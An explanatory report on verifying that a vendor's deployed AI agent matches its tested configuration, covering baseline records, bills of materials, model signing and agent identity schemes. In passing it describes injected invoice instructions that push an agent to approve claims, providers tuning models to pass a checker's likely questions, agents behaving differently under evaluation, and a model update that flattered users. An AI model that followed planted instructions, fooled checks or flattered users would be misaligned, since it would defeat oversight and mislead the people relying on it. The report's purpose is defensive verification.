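# Checking that another organisation's AI agent is the one that was tested

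## Why a test result may not apply to the agent that is running

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it plan and act in repeated steps. Many organisations now use agents that another company built, and they often trust them mainly because of a test report. The report describes a single configuration, meaning everything that can materially affect the agent's behaviour, on the dates of the tests, but the organisation depends on the agent running today, which may differ. Checking that the running agent matches the tested one, or is close enough for the results to still apply, draws on computer security, statistics and software testing.

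Suppose a motor insurer wants to use a vendor's claims-handling agent. The agent reads claim forms, photographs and repair invoices, looks up the policy, and emails the claimant when a document is missing. It can pay claims of up to $2,000 and passes the rest to a human assessor. In March the vendor tests the agent on 1,200 closed claims, and it wrongly pays 12. The vendor also tests it on 200 invoices containing hidden instructions to approve the claim, and the agent follows the instructions in four. The insurer finds these error rates tolerable and in April gives the agent access to its policy database and payment system. In September a manager notices that payments have risen by a tenth. Bad weather or a change in the agent might explain the rise, and nobody at the insurer knows whether the March figures still describe the agent.

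In this case the vendor is the builder, the organisation that made the agent and supplied the test results. The insurer is the relying party, the organisation that must decide whether to trust the agent. The insurer already has more information than is usually public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, although a paying customer may get more under contract.

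### The parts of an agent and who can change them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a loop of planning, acting and observing. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the results to the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from four other countries, adds tools, external data, memory and planning workflows to these parts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) also includes the filters, settings, hardware and routing behind a model's public name. In the insurer's case, these are the parts and the people who can change them.

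| Part | In the claims agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | The model that reads the claim and chooses the next step | The model's supplier, or whoever hosts a copy |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | "Refer any claim above $2,000" | The vendor, and anyone who runs the harness |
| Harness | The program that sends a chosen payment to the payment system | The vendor, or the host of the harness |
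| Tools | Policy lookup, email, payments | The insurer, the vendor, and makers of third-party components |
| Memory and external data | Notes on past claims, repair price lists | The agent as it works, the insurer's staff, and claimants through what they submit |
| Filters | A check for hidden instructions in invoices | The model's supplier, the vendor or the insurer |
| Settings | How long the model reasons, how much its wording varies | The vendor or the host |
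| Serving software, hardware and routing | The machines that run the model | The host of the model |

Changes outside a model's weights can considerably affect how an agent performs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three such changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent continued without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Customers who called the models directly, without the Claude Code harness, were not affected.

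Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the complaints. An experiment running only inside the company made this harder, and an unrelated display change hid the caching bug in most sessions. The company has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build. A builder can test its own agent in good faith and still be testing something different from what its customers run.

The servers that run a model can also affect the quality of its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault in August and September 2025 that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. An affected user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one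 customer could repeatedly get poor answers while another, using the same model name, noticed nothing.

### Where the agent runs

What the insurer can inspect depends on which organisation operates the computers that run the agent. That organisation is called the host, and an agent may have more than one.

In an on-site arrangement everything runs on the insurer's machines, so the insurer can compare the weights with the copy that the vendor tested, read the system prompt, log every action and hold back an update until it has run its own tests. This is about as much visibility as a relying party can get, but it does not guarantee that the agent matches the report. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers whose engineers work inside the customer's organisation and tailor the agent to its systems. If they do this after the tests, the report describes a different agent from the one the insurer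 runs.

Running the agent on site also creates a risk for the vendor. The insurer could shorten the system prompt, switch off a filter, or save on hardware by running a compressed copy of the model, and the altered agent would still carry the vendor's name and test figures. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has had a similar problem because it publishes its weights for other companies to host. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. The company traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts. In April 2026 it released a set of tests for checking whether a host runs the model correctly. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

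In a split arrangement, the harness runs at the insurer but calls a model on someone else's machines. The insurer can still examine the harness, its own prompt, the tools and the memory, and it can keep every request and reply. The model's host returns only a model name and some text. The insurer cannot see the weights, the host's filters or any instructions that the host adds. If the insurer reaches the model through a reseller, it may not know which company's machines produced the answer.

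The remote arrangement leaves the insurer the least to inspect. The whole agent runs on the vendor's side and uses a credential to access the insurer's systems. The insurer can see and restrict what passes between the agent and those systems, such as the records the agent reads and the payments it attempts. For anything else, it needs evidence from the vendor, who may not have it. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a vendor that isn't one of the three companies that make them is probably calling a model it cannot inspect. When a vendor runs the agent or its model, Reid and colleagues treat the customer and vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't enable either of them to inspect the other's part.

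### How the running agent comes to differ

An announced update is the easiest case, because the insurer learns that something has changed and, if it has the right to wait, can test the agent again before accepting the update. But the insurer cannot tell from the announcement how much the change will matter. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort to Claude Code users in the product, and its own evaluations had indicated slightly weaker results and much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade-off, and the company reversed the change about five weeks later.

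An unannounced update gives no such warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one in detail, a change to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI altered the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Within six days the name GPT-4o had covered at least three configurations, and for part of that time different users must have had different ones. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

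OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Its evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. An announcement with new test results would therefore have wrongly reassured a relying party.

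An insurer's agent would more likely call a model through OpenAI's developer interface than through ChatGPT, which is a finished product. The developer interface offers dated versions that OpenAI documents as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis doubt that even these dated names have referential stability, meaning that each name leads to the same configuration every time. They found that OpenAI's own identifier for the system behind a request kept changing while the dated name stayed the same. This shows that OpenAI changed how it serves the model, but not whether the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the identifier covers. Accidental faults also count as unannounced updates, because a host cannot announce a change it has not noticed.

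Substitution means that the host deliberately serves a different model, or a cheaper variant, under the name of the claimed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints (addresses at which a customer can call a model) from three unofficial resellers. It compared their answers to selected questions with those of known models, and 11 of the 24 failed to match the model they were sold as. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. The method yields probabilities and cannot establish what the reseller intended. Unofficial resellers also mostly hide who runs them, so the results don't show how often an established vendor would do the same. But the study does show how a substitute can pass an ordinary test. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score almost alike on a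 set of hard science questions (42.9% for Qwen and 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini), so a buyer who tested only with those questions could easily have missed the swap. On competition mathematics, Qwen scores 3.3% and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4%.

A provider can also conceal an update that it does not consider a substitution. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes the configuration and then tunes it to give the old answers to questions a checker is likely to ask.

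An agent's behaviour can change gradually, or drift, without any change to its software. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a hypothetical market-research agent that passes review and receives its credentials. Six weeks later it sends more queries to secondary search services, sounds certain about ambiguous questions and leaves out conflicting evidence. Its accumulated context and memory have changed its behaviour, although nobody has attacked it or altered its weights. The insurer's agent might similarly begin to ask for fewer documents if its memory filled up with notes on simple claims that assessors had approved with little scrutiny. The O'Reilly case is hypothetical, so the evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for updates, but the mechanism is plausible. Reid and colleagues note that agents can lose track of their task as an interaction grows long.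 Drift is hard to check for. A comparison of the agent's memory in March and September would find differences, because memory is meant to change, but the differences alone would not show whether the agent had become worse at handling claims.

### Three questions for the relying party

The O'Reilly article separates three questions that an organisation should be able to answer about an agent. For the insurer they come to this:

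- Who is this? The insurer needs proof of which agent is making a request and which organisation answers for it, which is the agent's identity.
- What may it do? Authorisation is the permission to take particular actions, for a particular party and until a particular time.
- Does it still behave like the agent that passed the tests? If it does, within stated limits, it has behavioural continuity. The article wants continued access to depend on evidence of this as well as on valid credentials.

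A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. The agent's behaviour has gone wrong, but the logs look legitimate because every entry carries its real identity and its permissions cover every action. The Centre also warns in the same guidance that agents may act differently during an evaluation, so even a good result on a later test does not fully answer the third question.

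### Some terms from cryptography and statistics

Checks on identity and authorisation use hashes, digital signatures, certificates and access tokens. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Identical files give the same hash, changing a single character gives a different one, and finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible in practice. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement, from an issuer that others trust, that a public key belongs to a named party. An access token is data that a service accepts as proof of permission, usually for a limited time. Whoever steals a simple token can generally use it as the owner would. The Australian Cyber Security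 Centre warns of this risk where organisations leave keys and tokens unchanged for long periods or share them between agents.

None of these devices measures behaviour. The insurer could hash every file, check every signature and still not know how often the agent wrongly pays a claim. Measuring behaviour requires statistics, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and a checker has to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. A test's false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged systems that it wrongly flags as changed, and its power is the share of real changes, of a given kind and size, that it detects.

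Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of Model Equality Testing, a method that checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. They tested it on endpoints running the stated model and on endpoints running a known substitute. The method wrongly flagged 4.67% of the unchanged endpoints and missed 18.67% of the substitutions, so it detected about 81% of them. At that false alarm rate, an insurer that ran the test every day on a model that never changed could expect about 17 false alarms a year. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce that number, but the test would then miss more real changes unless the insurer also collected more answers. Repeating the test helps less than the 81% detection rate suggests when the substitute closely resembles the original, because the test may miss the same substitution every day.

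## Recording exactly which agent was tested

Whether the March figures still apply in September depends on what counts as the same agent. The vendor might say nothing has changed because it has not released a new version, while the insurer's engineers might point to six months of accumulated memory and a new repair price list. Both could be right, so the two companies need to agree on a definition before either can check whether the agent is the one that was tested.

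### Three meanings of "the same agent"

The simplest comparison is between files. If the weights have the same hash in September as in March, they are identical, and the insurer can check the harness and the filters in the same way. Comparing files is enough to decide whether to accept a delivery, whether somebody has altered the software since its release, or whether a newly discovered security flaw affects a component. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a file's hash changes whether somebody has corrected a spelling mistake in a comment or replaced the whole model.

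A hash identifies a model file more precisely than a name does. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, a manual for a format that lists an AI system's components, gives the example of a public repository for the model Qwen3-8B. The repository holds four files, each storing the weights at a different level of precision to save memory (quantisation). A test report that mentions only "Qwen3-8B" could refer to any of them.

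An agent's configuration can change even if its model files don't. In the Claude Code case, the reasoning effort and system prompt changed while the weights stayed the same. The configuration is identical only if the settings, memory, tools and serving software match as well as the files. The insurer could then rely on the March results without a new test, or rerun a disputed claim under the original conditions. But the March error rate applies only to similar claims. An unchanged agent could make more mistakes in September if storms brought in hundreds of hail-damage claims and the March test contained few.

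The insurer may care less about the configuration than about the results. It could agree with the vendor that the agent counts as the same as long as it wrongly pays no more than 2% of claims. This definition gives a reason to keep an agent after a known change, such as a new price list, and it may be the only usable one when the insurer cannot inspect the host. But it covers only behaviour that somebody has measured. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, for example, score almost alike on science questions but far apart on mathematics. The insurer and the vendor also need to set the limit before they see new results, or each will be tempted to choose one that suits it.

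### When a test result stays attached to an agent

Ristea and Mavroudis say that an identifier, such as a product name or a hash, resolves to a configuration if some mechanism leads from one to the other. They write this as r(i) = s, where i is the identifier, r is the mechanism and s is the configuration. If the identifier leads to no configuration, r(i) = ⊥. The reference is stable over a context C if r(i; c) = s for every observation c within C, with the same configuration s each time. A context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these.

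The same identifier can therefore be stable in one context and unstable in a wider one. Git, a program developers use to track versions of files, has several kinds of identifier. A branch name follows the newest version by design, so it is stable only for short periods. A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but a developer can move or delete it. Git calculates a commit hash from the content, so the hash always refers to the same content.

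A safety claim is bound if its identifier is stable throughout the context in which people will use the claim and leads to an actual configuration. The second condition is needed because an identifier that consistently leads nowhere would still count as stable. An unbound claim may be true of the system tested, but nobody can later tell which system that was.

The insurer's test report says that the agent wrongly pays 1% of claims. This makes two assertions. The first is that some configuration wrongly paid 12 of 1,200 claims in March, which a careful test is enough to support. The second is that the insurer gets that same configuration whenever it uses the agent between April and September. The product name can't show this if the vendor updates the agent without renaming it.

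Suppose the insurer repeats the test in September and the agent wrongly pays 3% of the claims. The March figure may have been wrong, the second test may have used a different method, or the agent may have changed. A bound claim would let the insurer check directly whether the agent had changed, instead of guessing. Regulators faced a similar difficulty after reports in December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

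Under these definitions, a reference becomes unstable when its identifier leads to "materially different" configurations. Whoever applies the definitions has to judge what is material, which depends on the claim being made about the agent. The insurer has to make this judgement because its agent's memory changes with every case. If every change in memory were material, the March result would have stopped applying after the first case. The insurer and the vendor have to decide which parts must stay fixed and how much the others may change.

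### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

When a model runs on someone else's machines, the most precise identifier the host supplies may be a code attached to each answer. OpenAI has called its code system_fingerprint and says it identifies the backend configuration that served the request. The company has advised developers to treat a change in the code as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code is a stable reference.

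The researchers collected 69,600 responses between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests. They used the same prompt, account, network address and settings throughout, with the temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, set to zero. They varied only the time of the request, so any variation in the code came from OpenAI's side.

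| Model name requested | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated names returned fewer fingerprints than the undated name in the same family, but even the lowest count was 37. The fingerprints seem to depend partly on the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which it points to according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name.

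These figures show that the fingerprint is unstable, but not whether the models' behaviour changed, because the fingerprint's exact meaning is undocumented. A company that runs one model on many groups of servers, each with slightly different software, might return dozens of fingerprints for the same weights and almost the same behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that dated names do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. This is reasonable if each fingerprint stands for a separate configuration, but they did not compare the content of the answers, so their data cannot show whether the differences were material by their own definition.

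The insurer could store the fingerprints from the March test, but it would learn very little from seeing an unfamiliar one in September. It may also soon be unable to collect them. OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and has left it out of its newer Responses interface.

### A baseline record for the claims agent

A baseline record is a signed description of the tested configuration and its behaviour in the tests. It should also show how the signer knows each entry. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents a research assistant that tracks where its files came from. The software labels a link "observed" if it comes from a tool that names the file it works on, and "declared" if the model's output is the only evidence for it. It never changes a declared link to observed. The record below uses the same labels, where "observed" means that the vendor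 checked the entry itself and "declared" means that it relied on somebody else's word.

Here the vendor's agent calls a model that another company hosts. The model name, version numbers and settings are invented.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "example-model-2026-01-15", called directly from its maker. Weights hash: unknown to the vendor | Declared |
| System prompt | Hash of the template, and a list of the details the harness inserts. Text: withheld | Observed |
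| Harness | Version 3.2, with a hash of the installed package | Observed |
| Tools | Policy lookup 1.4, email 2.0, payments 1.1, with a hash of each definition | Observed |
| Memory at start | No notes on past claims; repair price list of 1 March, with its hash | Observed |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, high reasoning effort | Observed as sent |
| Filters | Vendor's invoice filter 1.3, with its hash | Observed |
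| Host's filters | Unknown to the vendor | None |
| Test suite | 1,200 closed claims and 200 invoices with hidden instructions, with hashes of both sets and of the scoring rules | Observed |
| Number of runs | One for each claim and each invoice, 9–13 March 2026 | Observed |
| Wrong payments | 12 of 1,200, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.6% to 1.7%) | Observed |
| Hidden instructions followed | 4 of 200, or 2.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 5.0%) | Observed |
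| Signer | The vendor, with its company signing key | – |
| Expiry | 30 June 2026, or earlier after a material change | – |

If the agent ran entirely on the insurer's machines, a hash of the weights would replace the dated model name, and the insurer could check that hash against its own copy of the weights.

If the harness inserts the date or the claimant's name into the system prompt, the hash of the full text changes whenever those values do, even if nobody has edited the instructions. Hashing the template separately avoids these false differences, provided the record also lists what the harness may insert.

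A tool's version number may not be enough either, because whoever runs the tool may be able to edit its written definition without releasing new software. The model relies partly on that definition to decide how to use the tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also warns that connected tool servers can insert instructions while the agent is working. A hash of each definition would reveal edits to it, but not instructions that arrive later in a tool's reply.

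The memory field records only the agent's starting memory, so for the months after March the insurer would also need a rule about what may enter the memory and who approves it. Sampling settings also matter, since wrong ones explained many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to Kimi. The vendor can observe only the settings it sends, and the host might ignore or override them.

The intervals show how much chance could have affected the results. These are Wilson intervals, which contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The agent wrongly paid 1% of the test claims, but its long-run rate on similar claims could plausibly be as high as 1.7%, so the March test supports a tolerance of 2% but not 1.5%. The range for hidden instructions is much wider because there were only 200 invoices. An insurer that wanted assurance of a rate below 3% would need a larger test.

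The number of runs affects how to calculate these ranges. If the vendor ran each of the 1,200 claims five times, it would have 6,000 results, but treating them as independent cases would usually make the range too narrow. The vendor should also keep the outcome for every claim, because two tests can each produce 12 wrong payments on entirely different claims, and the totals alone wouldn't show this.

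The expiry date is a matter of judgement. In this example, it would have made the insurer recheck the agent at the end of June, well before the manager noticed the higher payments. Ristea and Mavroudis note that auditing on a fixed schedule is costly and does not restore a stable reference. A date is still useful when the host might change the model without notice, because it limits how long the insurer relies on an old result. The companies also need to agree in advance which changes are large enough to need a new test.

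### When the vendor will not disclose a field

If the field for an agent's filter is empty, it could mean that the agent has no filter, that the vendor does not know about one, or that the vendor knows and will not say. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, addresses this problem for ordinary software. Under its guidance, whoever writes a record should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, and should have a process for handling questions about security-related information they have removed. If they withhold essential data about a component, the recipient may treat the record as incomplete.

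If the vendor withholds a system prompt, the insurer can negotiate, perhaps by asking for an independent tester to read it under a confidentiality agreement. Negotiation with the vendor will not help with the hash of a hosted model's weights, because the vendor does not have it. The insurer would have to ask the model's maker for the hash, choose an agent whose weights it can inspect, or accept that the hash will be missing.

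A vendor can also commit to a text without disclosing it by recording a hash of it. If it records a hash of the system prompt in March, it cannot later present a different prompt as the original. A hash alone doesn't hide an entry that has only a few likely values, such as the temperature setting, because anyone could hash each value and find the match. To prevent this, the vendor can add a long random string to the entry before hashing it and reveal the string only to the person who checks. Showing that the running agent still uses the recorded prompt takes further evidence, such as hardware attestation (a signed report of the software on a machine).

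If the vendor can identify a model only by name, it should record the dated name, the company that served the model, the region and the dates of the tests. These details narrow the claim but do not tie it to one exact configuration. The insurer should therefore treat it as unproven that the deployed agent has the same configuration as the tested one, rely on an agreed tolerance for differences in behaviour, and set an earlier expiry date.

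### Formats for listing components and signing models

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, grouped into seven clusters covering the list itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the list should include a name, version, producer and hash, with the hash marked "unknown" if the list's author has no access to the model file. The list's author signs it and may be a different organisation from the model's producer, as in the insurer's case.

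These elements cover only part of the baseline record. The system prompt, the starting memory and the sampling settings have no separate elements. The performance cluster covers security benchmarks and operational measures such as uptime, so the rate of wrong payments does not clearly fit there. The group also considered an element for how much an AI system decides on its own but left it out, partly because different countries may deal with autonomy through other rules.

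CISA identifies CycloneDX and SPDX as the two SBOM formats in wide use. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is in its second edition. The OWASP CycloneDX guide to machine-learning models, published in March 2026, uses version 1.7 of the format, which has fields for the exact model file, prompt templates and test scores with confidence intervals. A completed field can still be wrong. One example in the guide gives a score of 58.2 with an interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which does not contain the score. OWASP CycloneDX's *cyclonedx v2.0 coming soon* announces a new version for autumn 2026 that comes closer to a baseline record for agents. It would list the tools an agent may call, the points at which a person must approve an action, and the agent's observed behaviour.

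SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets that cover training methods, performance and runtime requirements. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that features might change before the final release.

Researchers have proposed extending bills of materials to agents. The Agent Bill of Materials in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* requires the model and tool versions and a hash of the system prompt, taken when the agent loads it. A hash of the starting memory is optional, but should be required for an agent like the insurer's. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) lists permissions, memory and approval points, and links to existing bills of materials for the rest. Together, they would cover most of the configuration fields in the baseline record, but neither is an established standard.

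Frequent updates are a practical problem for all these lists. CISA expects a new SBOM with every version, but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. The same could happen with a hosted agent, which is also frequently updated cloud software.

Model signing has the narrower purpose of showing who published a set of files and that nobody has altered them since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher's software hashes every file in a bundle, such as the weights, configuration files and datasets, then signs the list of hashes and stores the signature in a separate file. The recipient checks the signature and compares the listed hashes with those of its own copy. Sigstore's *model-signing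 1.1.1* (2025), a software package for doing this, is still labelled "alpha", meaning an early stage of development.

Companies already use the format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes using the format for folders of material that extend what an agent can do. A strict check fails if somebody adds a file to the folder after signing. A vendor could sign the harness, prompt template and tool definitions of a claims agent in much the same way.

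Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, objects that model signing covers stored files but not the answers a model produces, and that CycloneDX and SPDX provide no cryptographic verification. The second objection is too strong if it means that these lists cannot be signed, since the G7 group's minimum elements include a signature. But a signature shows only who wrote the list, which may still describe the wrong model. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records linking the training data, the weights, any quantised copy and the deployment to each answer. This would bring the record much closer to the running agent, but the proposal was one person's draft and expired in October 2026 under the rules of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

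How well a signature identifies the signer depends on the key or certificate used. The Open Source Security Foundation's format accepts certificates from a company's own issuer, but it also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, where no outside issuer confirms who owns the key. A valid signature made with a bare key shows only that the key's holder signed the files, so the insurer must find out separately whether that holder is the vendor.

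## Checking who the agent belongs to

The insurer needs to check a signed file only once, when it arrives. But an agent running on the vendor's machines may send thousands of requests a week to the insurer's systems, and an impostor could send requests that appear to come from that agent. For each request, the insurer needs to know which agent sent it and which organisation is responsible for that agent.

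### One request from the claims agent

Suppose the agent asks the insurer's payment system to pay $1,450 on a hail-damage claim. They connect using mutual TLS, a form of the protocol that secures websites, but with both sides proving who they are. The check on the agent's identity then goes as follows.

1. The vendor has already created a pair of keys for the agent. The harness keeps the secret one.
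2. The harness sends a certificate from the vendor's issuer for the name "claims-agent.vendor.example". Anyone could have copied this certificate, so receiving it proves nothing about the sender.
3. The harness signs a record of the messages that opened the connection, including random numbers from both ends. The insurer checks this signature with the public key in the certificate. Only a holder of the secret key could have made it, and a recording of it would fail on a later connection because the random numbers would differ.
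4. The insurer checks the issuer's signature on the certificate. If the issuer has its own certificate from a higher issuer, the insurer follows the chain until it reaches a root, meaning a public key that it has already decided to trust.
5. The insurer checks that the certificate has not expired.
6. The insurer checks that the issuer has not revoked the certificate early, either by consulting a list of revoked certificates or by asking the issuer's server.

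If every check succeeds, the sender controls a key that the vendor's issuer assigned to the claims agent. The checks do not establish whether that agent is authorised to pay $1,450.

Expiry and revocation both limit the use of a stolen key. If the certificate lasts a year, the insurer depends on the vendor noticing the theft and on having a recent copy of the revocation list. An insurer that downloads the list once a day could accept a revoked certificate for almost 24 hours. Short-lived certificates reduce this dependence. SPIRE, a program that issues them to software, makes them last one hour by default and renews them automatically, without a new test of the agent.

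Many agents use weaker credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that API keys (fixed passwords for programs) and bearer tokens (which work for anyone who holds them) do not prove identity. Agents carry them between networks and tools, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends tying tokens to a key, for example with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Under DPoP, the harness uses the key to sign the request's address and type, the time and a hash of the token, so a thief with only the token cannot use it. The signature does not cover the payment amount, which still depends on the secure connection for protection.

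*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which the agent signs every operation separately. It is an individual's draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not adopted as a standard. Sharif objects that TLS certificates identify a machine and that OAuth, the usual system for issuing access tokens, identifies only the "container" in which an agent runs. This is true if the vendor gives one key to a whole server. But a vendor can also give each agent, or each running copy, its own key, and the certificate then identifies that particular agent or copy.

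### Accepting certificates from another organisation

The insurer and the vendor probably each run their own issuer, and neither has a reason to put the other in charge of its certificates. Federation lets the insurer check the vendor's certificates without a common root authority. The vendor sends the insurer its root public keys, and the insurer stores them as the keys for names ending in "vendor.example". If the agent also has to check the insurer's systems, the insurer sends its own root public keys in return.

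The first exchange matters most, because an attacker who replaced the keys then could impersonate every agent the vendor runs. The companies could confirm the keys when they sign the contract, or download them from a web address that an established public authority has certified. After that, the insurer's software can fetch new keys automatically whenever the vendor replaces them.

The insurer must also confine each issuer to its own namespace, the set of names it may certify. Suppose the insurer works with a claims vendor, a law firm and a chain of repair shops, and pools their root keys with its own. The repair chain's issuer could then sign a certificate for "payment-approver.insurer.example", and the insurer's systems would accept it. An intruder who broke into the weakest of the four issuers could impersonate any agent at any of the companies. To prevent this, the insurer's software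 should read the organisation's name in the certificate and then verify the certificate using only the keys stored for that organisation.

The lack of such a limit has caused problems on the web. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued certificates for Google's domains. Browsers allowed DigiNotar to certify any site, so they accepted the certificates.

Confinement does not stop the vendor from giving the name "claims-agent" to another program in its own namespace, either deliberately or through an administrator's carelessness. In a reader's comment under the NIST post, the company Hushmesh points out that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those in its operators and key management, and that these become part of every relying party's decision. The insurer therefore needs to ask who at the vendor can obtain a certificate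 in the agent's name.

Products for managing agent identities do not always work across organisations. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* says that the platforms it discusses each work within a single trust domain, where one system issues the identities and can follow every step an agent takes. The insurer cannot follow an agent this way when it runs on the vendor's machines.

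### What each scheme identifies

The news site Forkast (2026) reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. The main candidates differ in what they bind together, and none requires an exact record of both the model and the prompt.

| Scheme | What it binds | Model or prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | A public key to a name | No standard field |
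| SPIFFE | A key or short-lived token to a program's name within one organisation | Not required; the vendor may put a version in the name |
| WIMSE | A key to a program's name, with proof that can accompany each request | Not required |
| OpenID Connect | An issuer and an account to a set of signed statements | Not in the core standard; a proposed extension has fields for model and agent version |
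| Decentralised identifier | An identifier to a document that lists public keys | Not required; a separate credential may include it |
| Signed A2A agent card | A description of an agent to the signer's key | The agent's version number, which the vendor chooses |

X.509 is the certificate format that TLS uses. An issuer could put a hash of the agent's configuration in a private extension, but this would help the insurer only if both companies had agreed on what the extension meant.

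SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives names to running programs, which it calls workloads. The claims agent's name might be "spiffe://vendor.example/claims-agent". SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, examines the machine and the program before it issues a certificate. The vendor can make the certificate depend on a hash of the program file, so that an altered harness would not get one. But if the harness downloads its prompt after starting and calls a model on another company's servers, the prompt and the model can both change without affecting the hash.

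WIMSE, or Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, is an IETF working group whose specifications build on this approach. Companies often end a TLS connection at a gateway, so the payment system behind it never receives the agent's proof directly. WIMSE's credentials let the harness include proof that it holds its key in the request itself, so the proof can pass through the gateway. In August, NIST described this work as an emerging standard.

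OpenID Connect lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The service that holds the account, called the issuer, signs a token containing its address, an account identifier, the intended recipient and an expiry time. The insurer has to check the issuer and the account together, because two issuers could each have an account called "claims-agent". A proposed extension called OpenID Connect for Agents adds fields for the agent's provider, model and version. These fields would let the insurer notice a declared change of model, though the declaration could be wrong.

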